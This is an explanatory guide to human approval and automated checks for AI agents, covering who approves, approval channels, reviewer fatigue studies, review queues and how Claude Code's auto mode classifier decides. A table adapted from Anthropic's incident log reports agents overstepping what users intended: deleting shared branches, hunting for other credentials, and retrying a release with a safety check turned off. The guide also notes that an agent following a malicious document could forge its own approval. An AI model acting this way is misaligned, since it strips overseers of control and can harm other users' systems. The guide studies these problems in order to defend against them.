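| A budget | The limits, before the work starts | Any mistake that stays within the limits |

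Approving each tool call gives the most control over single actions, but the approver doesn't see the task as a whole. A database owner who sees only the command to delete a column can't tell whether the agent checked for reports that use it.

A plan shows more of the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent investigates and proposes changes, which the user can edit before accepting. The user then chooses whether to approve later edits one by one or switch to the automatic mode. Switching to the automatic mode also gives permission for steps that were not in the plan.

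Approving a finished product works well for code, since a change on a separate branch doesn't affect customers until someone merges it, but it works badly if the agent has already acted on live systems before the review. A pull request can also contain a command that runs automatically after the merge. If that command deletes the column, whoever approves the merge also approves the deletion, perhaps without realising it.

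Budgets suit frequent, similar actions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, described its payroll agent in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on total transfers. The ceiling is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The ceiling limits the damage from a large error, but an overpayment smaller than the margin would still go through.

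A budget needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. An agent that may make payments of up to $500 without approval could still spend $18,000 by making 40 payments of $450. Most organisations will want to combine different levels of approval. The payments company could let its agent work freely in the test copy, have the engineer approve the plan, and have the database owner approve the exact deletion command.

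### Who may approve

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that nobody can both start and complete it. In many finance departments, for example, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. This makes fraud harder and brings in someone who doesn't share the first person's assumptions.

The engineer who asked for the column's deletion already believes nothing uses it and wants the task finished. The database owner has less reason to hurry and knows more about what could break. The engineer can't approve the deletion on the owner's behalf, because an agent should have no more authority than its user, as IMDA also recommends. But for changes to the engineer's own branch, the requester is the best approver, because they know best what they wanted.

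In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that companies can apply separation of duties to agents by requiring independent approval, but that other safeguards don't carry over. An employee with permission to do something may hold back because it seems inappropriate, or because a mistake could get them fired or damage their reputation. An agent faces no such penalty, and the organisation can't assume that it will show the same restraint. A company may therefore need to require formal approval for some actions that it has always left to the judgement of experienced staff.

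An agent should not approve its own work. Anthropic says that Claude Code's automatic mode, by default, blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. It also blocks comments that another program would treat as a command to merge or deploy.

If the agent submits code under its own account, these blocks don't stop the engineer who directed the work from approving it and appearing in the records as an independent reviewer. The company can prevent this by counting whoever directed the agent as an author of the change and requiring someone else to approve it.

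### What the request must show

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs or raw data. For a high-risk action, the company can also require approvers to write down their reasons, whether they approve or refuse. CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. An explanation helps, but one written by the agent can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, so the request should also include the exact command.

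The database owner might receive this request:

```
Action:          Delete a column from the live payments database
Exact command:   ALTER TABLE payments DROP COLUMN fee_code;
Requested by:    The payments engineer
Readers found:   Monthly finance report. The finance analyst approved
                 a new version, and its totals match in the test copy.
Not searched:    Spreadsheets that finance staff keep themselves
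If it is wrong:  Restore from last night's backup, about two hours
Expires:         Friday, 17:00. Without an answer, nothing happens.
```

The line on what the agent has not searched follows the rule in the company's context file.

### When nobody answers

IMDA advises refusing an agent's action by default if nobody can reach the approver or no approval policy covers the action. Claude Code applies this default to certain dangerous deletions, such as removing the user's entire home folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs in automatic mode in the terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before the harness refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered requests, the harness refuses further deletions of this kind without asking until the user sends a new message.

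Two minutes is a reasonable time to wait for a programmer at a keyboard, but a database owner may need a day, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. Refusing an action because nobody has answered can also be risky. If the agent notices on a Saturday night that a payment looks fraudulent, the company could lose the money by waiting until Monday. For urgent cases, the company can name a deputy or approve in advance a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding the payment without cancelling it.

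An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. Shajari gives the example of an agent's trading order that waits in a queue after approval. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, but a program that checks only for an earlier approval would still send the order. His design checks again at the moment of action and rejects outdated approvals. He tested it only on trading, with a simulated broker.

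### A channel the agent cannot write to

The approver's answer also has to reach the harness safely. If approval is just a message in the agent's conversation, a confused agent could mistake other text for the approver's consent, and an agent following instructions from a malicious document might even write the approval itself. Mouzouni therefore proposes three conditions for the most serious actions: the approval channel is outside the agent's environment, the agent can neither read it nor write to it, and the approver proves their identity separately, for example with a fingerprint. An agent that could read the channel could copy a one-time code and enter it.

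Mouzouni compared these conditions with the published security designs of four agent platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google, and found that none met all three. His prototype passed all eight of his tests, but it only simulated the separate channel.

At the payments company, the harness could send the request to an approval system where the database owner logs in with their own account. The system would record the owner's decision along with the exact command, and the harness would run only that command. If the agent changed a single word of the command, it would need a new approval.

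A separate channel prevents forged approvals, but a person can still approve something carelessly. In one of Mouzouni's tests, an agent tries to email confidential prices. Ordinary role-based permissions let the email through, while his design stops it because every email requires strong approval. The prices therefore stay confidential only if the approver notices them.

### What an instruction authorises

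People also give consent through written instructions, and agents can read too much into such instructions. Anthropic adapted these cases from its internal log of incidents in which its agents did more than users intended.

| What happened first | What the agent did | Why the user had not clearly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them | The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer |
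| The user wrote "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it | The job could have been someone else's |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and files for other credentials | Those credentials might have been for a different task |
| The agent wanted to share a script to help with debugging | Prepared to post it on an outside website | The script could have been confidential |
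| A safety check stopped a software release | Tried again with the check turned off | The release could have affected systems that other people use |

In all five cases the agent was pursuing the user's goal, and its action would have looked like sensible problem-solving to someone who considered only that goal. Anthropic's automatic mode applies a stricter test, under which a user's request authorises only what it states and anything the agent chooses for itself needs further consent. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to make the change.

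According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block during the work must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch, because it doesn't say which branch. Permission covers one action unless the user says it is standing. If the user sets a limit, such as "wait until I review before deploying", it stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the harness may drop the message containing the limit when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

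Agents can also exceed what the user approved when they pass work to one another. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, and they look just like a user's request. If the main agent wrongly takes "clean up old branches" to include shared branches, the subagent receives a clear order to delete them. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still be compared with the user's original words.

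An agent that read instructions this strictly and stopped to ask about each of 30 branches would be slower than a person doing the job by hand. It could instead list the branch names with their owners and the dates of their last changes, and ask once. The answer would apply only to those branches.

The engineer who asked the agent to delete the column knew that the payment service no longer used it, and assumed that nothing else did either. The instruction seems to pass the test because it names the column exactly, but once the agent learns that the finance report uses the column, it should go back to the engineer before asking the database owner, because the engineer might no longer want the deletion.

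### Does approval add safety or only delay?

A common objection to requiring approval for every action is that it slows the work without making it safer because, as Huang and Zhou note, approval fatigue leads people to approve requests by reflex. This is a good argument against asking about every file edit, and the criteria above would remove most such requests.

A stronger version of the objection is that companies should let an automated check decide everything if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Anthropic, which sells such a check, says the check should not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. That advice is based on how accurate today's checks are, and it could change.

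However accurate an agent is, some decisions need an accountable person who can explain them, has the authority to make them and bears the consequences if they are wrong. Mouzouni places dismissing an employee in a category of actions that agents can't even request. An employee who loses their job can reasonably expect that someone considered their case and will answer for the decision, even if software would have made fewer mistakes.

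Accountability doesn't always require a person to look at each case, since someone can be accountable for setting the limits. The human resources director at Terminal 3 is accountable for the payroll run without approving every salary. A supplier who receives the right amount on time has no reason to complain that nobody looked at the invoice. Having a person decide each case matters most when the person affected is owed reasons, or when a law or contract requires a named person to decide.

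## How well and how fast people review

A database owner who has all the relevant facts can still approve a harmful request without reading it properly, especially when requests are frequent and nearly all harmless. Reviewers also take longer to answer when requests are frequent, so a company that sends them more requests can get worse and slower decisions.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a paid coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

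The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6 percent), while the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent). The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

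The testers had little reason to be careful. The project wasn't theirs, none of their data was at risk, and people in a paid study may assume the organisers have made everything safe. A database owner who would have to repair the damage would probably read more closely.

The danger was also visible in the command itself, so the experiment tested attention more than organisational knowledge. But the command to delete the fee code column looks ordinary. A careful database owner might know about the finance report when a classifier does not, and the experiment can't show which would do better on such a request.

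Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. It reported how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier let through, but not how many harmless ones they refused in the same sessions, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The study design in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) avoids this problem by also measuring whether the agent completes the actions its task requires and how much of people's time it takes up.

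The fall from 17 to 5 percent also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the command late or whether it chose the position at random. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Even so, these limits would have to account for a very large gap. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

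### What a person adds to the classifier

A company might require both the classifier and a person to approve every action, hoping to combine their strengths. Anthropic's figures show that, in the experiment, this would have stopped 800 commands that people approved but the classifier blocked, and 6 that the classifier allowed but people refused.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
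|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent: 137 that both caught, 800 that only the classifier caught and 6 that only the person caught. Adding the person to the classifier therefore raises the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points and requires someone to answer every request in every session, while adding the classifier to the person raises it by 76 points.

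People were worse at catching the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused 6 of the 116 it allowed (5 percent), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15 percent). If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both people and the classifier to recognise as dangerous. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore underestimate how much harm gets past both checks.

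The 0.6-point figure applies to people who see every request. The experiment did not test people who see only a few difficult requests a day and could spend much longer on each.

### Fatigue, habit and missing information

Approval fatigue is the fall in a reviewer's attention after many mostly harmless requests. Psychologists studied similar problems long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it properly. Reviewing an agent's requests can cause both problems, because harmful requests are rare and the agent has already proposed what to do.

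Research on software prompts is a closer comparison. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies which found that few users read or understand the permissions an app requests when they install it, and that people habitually accept consent forms that look like familiar boilerplate. How well a warning works depends heavily on its design.

Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result in Anthropic's experiment, because people approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the command, or trusted the test environment. Shorter sessions would not solve any of these problems.

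*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) distinguishes between users who don't review an agent's actions and users who aren't given enough information to judge them. It examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the approval request was uninformative, and a few involved both. One request showed only the command `python3 setup.py`. This looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so nobody could judge it from the prompt, however carefully they read.

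*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?" with no context. The payments company's database owner receives a fuller request, which lists the readers found and the systems not searched. This is meant to supply the missing context, but it doesn't help if the owner has stopped reading the requests.

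### Approved actions and rejected plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve. Anthropic thinks many users approve single actions by reflex but examine plans more closely.

Careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly all actions were harmless. If 20 of every 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent. The experiment with planted commands is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

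The two rates are also hard to compare because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a plan has 16, and the user objects to each one 3 percent of the time, independently of the others. The share of plans the user rejects is then

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent, the same as Anthropic's figure, although the user pays no more attention to each decision than before. Real decisions are not independent, and 16 is an invented number chosen to fit. But the calculation shows that closer reading isn't needed to explain the difference. A user who rejects a plan may also simply prefer another approach, without having noticed any danger. And people who ask for a plan in the first place may be more careful than those who don't.

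The figures suggest that people use plans to change what the agent will do, which is a good reason to ask for approval when it presents a plan. To find out whether people also catch more harm at that stage, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many reviewers object.

Repeated approval is also weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a harness stops asking once someone has approved the same kind of action ten times, it could be relying on approvals the person gave because they were tired.

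### Users who switch the prompts off

Many people avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic gives three measures for Claude Code, of which the third dates from June 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that start with all permission prompts off | 25% |
| Users who have ever turned prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |

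The first row is the clearest measure of work without any prompts. The second row includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a single command, so it doesn't mean that 62 percent of users work unsupervised. Many of the rules in the third row are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost any action, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic says the share of users with such rules is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

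A company that relies on manual approval should therefore check how its staff have configured their agents. The company can stop staff from turning prompts off, but that alone may only lead them to approve more prompts without thinking. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the automatic mode because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

### When everything except review gets faster

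Reviewers also limit how much an organisation gains from fast agents. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law from computing, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Suppose a change at the payments company takes ten days from request to release, including two days of review. If an agent does the other eight days of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole change takes 2.8 days, 3.6 times faster than before. Even if the agent did its part instantly, the two days of review would limit the overall speedup to five times.

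In general, if review takes a share s of the original time and everything else becomes k times faster, the new time is s + (1 − s)/k of the old one, and

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s. Here s is 0.2, so the limit is 5.

| | Review | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 2 days | 8 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Everything else 10 times faster | 2 days | 0.8 days | 2.8 days | 3.6 |
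| Everything else 100 times faster | 2 days | 0.08 days | 2.08 days | 4.8 |
| Everything else 10 times faster, review twice as fast | 1 day | 0.8 days | 1.8 days | 5.6 |

Once the agent has made the other work ten times faster, review takes up 71 percent of the remaining time. Halving the review time then saves more time than making the other work ten times faster again.

Of the two days that pass, the reviewer may spend only 20 minutes reading. A company should measure reading and waiting separately, because shortening the queue could save days, far more than the minutes saved by faster reading.

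### Why a queue grows before reviewers run out of time

Amdahl's law treats the amount of work as fixed, but faster agents also produce more changes to review. Suppose a reviewer needs an average of 10 minutes per request, and so can handle 6 an hour. If 4 arrive each hour, the average request takes half an hour from arrival to decision. If 5.5 arrive, it takes two hours, even though the reviewer can still keep up.

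These figures come from a standard queueing model. The model assumes that one reviewer takes requests in order and never stops, that requests arrive at random, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the queue has settled into a steady pattern.

Let λ be the number of arrivals per hour, μ the number the reviewer can handle per hour, L the average number of requests waiting or under review, and W the average time in hours until a decision. A new request has to wait for the L requests ahead of it and then for its own review, so W = (L + 1)/μ. While it waits, λW more requests arrive, and in a steady queue this equals the average number present, so L = λW. Combining the two gives

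W = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |

At 6 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. Delays are already long just below that rate, because requests arrive unevenly and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a burst. Variation in review times adds to the delay. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the average delay at 5.5 arrivals an hour would be about 65 minutes instead of two hours, so standard requests that are quick to check help everyone in the queue. Actual delays are longer than the model predicts because reviewers also have meetings and go home at night.

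Slow queues put pressure on reviewers to check less carefully. If the reviewer who receives 5.5 requests an hour cut the average review from 10 minutes to 7.5, requests would take 24 minutes instead of two hours. The people waiting would notice the improvement immediately, but a mistake the reviewer missed might not be discovered for months.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

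The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Review changed as follows.

| Measure | Before | April 2026, or late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
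| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers' reading load may have more than doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and they took less in early 2026. Among pull requests that received comments from a human reviewer, this threshold rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass careful human review rather than by reviewing faster.

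People who approve a change without comment may still have reviewed it carefully. They may have found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the small problems that people used to comment on. The available measures of quality held steady. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

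He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss many defects, live incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company's label for AI-written changes may also capture safer ones more often. Much of the earlier human review may have caught few serious defects, automated review may have replaced what was lost, or the damage may not have appeared yet. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It also covers a single company that embraced AI and placed no limits on its use.

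*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites similar findings from Faros AI, based on data from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31 percent. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market.

### From more code to more software

The same narrowing appears across many projects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

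| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | Not estimated |

Demirer and colleagues report 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases from the three generations of tools combined. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the commit figure includes agents that work alone and the release figure does not. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases. The release estimates also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

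Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still depend on people. They fit a simplified model of software production to the autocomplete results and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. A value of zero would mean the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code would be useless without extra human work. At 0.25, extra code can substitute for only a little of that work.

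The study doesn't separate review from the other stages, which include testing, combining changes and deciding what to publish. Counting releases can also hide progress, because a team that publishes monthly will have the same number of releases even if each one contains twice as many improvements. However, the researchers found no increase in total use of new apps in the app stores they studied, so there is little sign that users got much more from the extra code.

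Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck within the company. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But more code still takes longer to review, and an engineer who used to spend an eighth of the working day reviewing code would need the entire day to review eight times as much at the same pace.

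Anthropic now has a model review every proposed code change before it merges. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this review would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the review would have helped, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the engineers would have had to read.

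### What each remedy gives up

A company with too much to review can reduce the number of decisions, check only some of the work, check it later, or add human or automated reviewers.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger approvals | More attention for each request | Control over individual steps |
| Sampling | Less reading | Most one-off mistakes |
| Review after the fact | The agent doesn't wait | The chance to prevent harm |
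| More reviewers | Shorter queues | Money, and sometimes relevant knowledge |
| A first pass by a model | People can concentrate on risky work | Close human reading of what the model rates as safe |

**Fewer, larger approvals.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares an agent that sends its reviewer 5 actions a day with one that sends 500. In the second case, a harmful action late in the day is likely to get through. However, a single approval that covers a week's work may be too large for anyone to examine. Osmani recommends keeping pull requests small because reviewers tend to reject very large ones outright or approve them without reading them properly. The company could have the engineer approve one plan and then review the resulting code in small pieces.

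Osmani also recommends refusing to review a change without a statement of its purpose, the test results and proof that someone ran it. The agent can record what it was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. Otherwise the reviewer has to work these out from the code, which is slow.

**Sampling.** If a reviewer checks a random 10 percent of an agent's actions, a harmful action that happens once has a 90 percent chance of going unread. A mistake that the agent makes 20 times has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of appearing in the sample at least once. If the reviewer recognises the mistake only half the time, the chance of catching it falls to 64 percent. Sampling therefore suits frequent, reversible work, where the aim is to find and correct recurring faults, but it wouldn't protect against a single irreversible action, such as deleting a column of data.

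If people review an agent's actions afterwards, the agent can continue immediately, and the reviewer can go through similar actions together at a convenient time. However, a review backlog causes no visible delay, so the company may not notice that nobody has looked at the work for a month. Setting a deadline for each review helps, and so does pausing new work when the backlog gets too long.

**More reviewers.** In the queue model, with 5.5 arrivals an hour, adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue cuts the average request's time from two hours to about 13 minutes. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests moving staff towards the later stages of software development, such as merging and releasing. But a new colleague could clear the database owner's queue quickly without knowing which columns finance uses.

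Osmani has programming agents sort incoming pull requests into those that look safe, those that need work and those that are high-risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the first group and much longer on the last, and makes every merge decision himself. The model could put a harmful change in the safe group, which he checks least closely. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier had missed, even though they did not know its verdict. People might be even less careful if they knew that a model had already labelled something safe.

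Several models can check each other, but they may miss the same problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 expert scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. On these figures, an AI reviewer adds most to a panel of people, and a second AI reviewer adds less than the first.

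Different products may overlap less in what they flag. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4 percent were flagged by just one of them. Osmani takes this as a reason to use two different tools. But low overlap can also come from false alarms, since tools that make different mistakes will rarely flag the same line. A company should therefore check how many of the findings are real before it adds another tool.

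### Testing reviewers with planted requests

An organisation can test its own reviewers by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. The approval system occasionally shows them a harmful request that will not run even if they approve it, then shows an explanation of the test as soon as they answer. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when. Knowing this may make them more alert than usual, but that isn't a disadvantage if the tests continue.

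Some of the planted requests should look harmful only to someone who knows the organisation. The payments company could include a request to delete a column that a quarterly report still uses, alongside one to erase an entire table. It should also count how many harmless requests reviewers refuse, so that a reviewer who refuses everything does not look perfect.

If a reviewer refuses 8 of 10 planted requests, their true refusal rate could be from about 44 to 97 percent, so the company would do better to combine results from several reviewers over several months. If reviewers catch the erased table but miss the column, the requests need more context, or the wrong people are answering them. If they catch both in the morning and miss both late in the day, they are getting too many requests.

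## Replacing approvals with automated checks

If planted requests show that reviewers miss many harmful actions, a company can hand some approvals to software. Automated checks don't get tired, but they can use only the information they're given. Some apply fixed rules and always give the same answer to the same input. Others are classifiers, models that judge whether an action is harmful and whether the user asked for it.

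### Checks that follow fixed rules

A test runs code and compares the result with an expected one. An allowlist names the commands or destinations that an agent may use. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks the agent's programs can reach, whatever command the agent runs. A policy rule requires some condition, such as the database owner's approval, before an action can go ahead.

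The company can inspect all of these in advance, but none accounts for a fact that nobody built into it. The next table shows how each would handle deleting the fee code column, with a classifier for comparison.

| Check | What it goes by | Result for the column | What it can't take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the payment service still works | All pass | The finance report, which is in another tool |
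| Allowlist | Whether the command is on the list | Stops the deletion if the list leaves out schema changes | Whether anyone uses this particular column |
| Sandbox | Which systems the agent can reach | The agent can delete the column only in the test copy | Whether the change is ready for the live database |
| Policy rule | Whether the owner has approved the exact command | The deletion waits | Whether the owner knew about the report |
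| Classifier | The request, the agent's commands and some written context | Depends on what the request and the context include | Anything that nobody wrote down where the classifier can read it |

The sandbox and the policy rule protect the finance report better than the tests do, although neither contains information about finance. They stop or hold every change to the live schema, including harmless ones. Fixed rules therefore suit actions that the company is willing to stop or delay every time.

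A rule that checks only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, a common command for removing files that a program can easily rebuild. A file in each project determines what the command deletes, which could be a folder of temporary output or the source code and its whole history.

Many of the rules people write for agents have no built-in automated check to enforce them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4 to 16 percent matched a control already built into Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls compare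 commands and file paths and can't check whether a change contains a secret. A language model did the matching, and two security practitioners checked a sample. The search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files.

Yan counted a control as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including who must approve the action. By that standard, Claude Code's ordinary approval prompt wouldn't match the payments company's rule about schema changes, because the prompt goes to the engineer using the agent and the rule requires the database owner's approval. A company can enforce more of its rules with custom software, such as a hook that looks up the owner's decision, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

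### What a classifier adds

A classifier can compare an action with what the user asked for. In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule banning the role would also have stopped administrators who needed it.

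This comparison wouldn't help at the payments company, because deleting the column is what the engineer asked the agent to do. A language model might guess from the name `fee_code` that finance uses the column, as the database owner might. The company can't rely on that guess, and doesn't need to if it can tell the classifier that finance uses the column.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

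Claude Code's automatic mode, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combines fixed rules with a classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the deny, ask and allow rules that the company and the user have written. It sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the working folder go ahead without the classifier, except for edits to certain protected files.
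3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the folder.

Anthropic lets ordinary edits skip the classifier because programmers can review and undo them through version control, and because checking each one would slow routine work.

The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model outputs only whether to block the action, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the model reviews the same material in a slower second stage, where it reasons through the case before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, Claude Code normally brings in a person.

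Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the agent's commands and the contents of CLAUDE.md. It leaves out the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out tool results because they may contain hostile text from a web page or file. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to take control of it.

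Leaving out the results can hide mistakes from the classifier. Suppose the payments agent searches the list of report columns, finds that the finance report reads `fee_code`, and deletes the column anyway. The classifier would receive the deletion command but not the search result that showed it was a mistake. But when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to judge.

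### Telling the classifier about the organisation

By default, the classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the remote repositories already connected to it. Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode describes four settings that change this. The entries in the last column are invented for the payments company.

| Setting | Effect | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| `environment` | Describes the company's systems and says which are trusted or sensitive | "The live payments database is a sensitive target. Its test copy is not." |
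| `soft_deny` | Blocks an action unless an exception applies or the user asks for exactly that action | "Restarting servers that other teams use" |
| `allow` | Makes an exception to a soft block | "Resetting the test copy of the payments database" |
| `hard_deny` | Blocks an action whatever the user says | "Changing the live database schema. The approval system runs approved changes." |

These entries are written in ordinary sentences, and Anthropic suggests describing the systems as one would to a new engineer. Facts from the log of interventions help the agent choose what to do when they are in a context file, and adding them to these settings also helps determine what the agent is allowed to do.

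The agent and the classifier both read CLAUDE.md, so an outdated line there can mislead both. The classifier would see the line saying that the finance report reads `payments.fee_code` if the company kept it in that file. It would not see the longer list in `docs/report-columns.md`, because the agent opens that document with a tool call and Claude Code withholds the result from the classifier. Moving details into separate documents saves room in the agent's prompt, but any fact the classifier needs should stay in CLAUDE.md or the settings.

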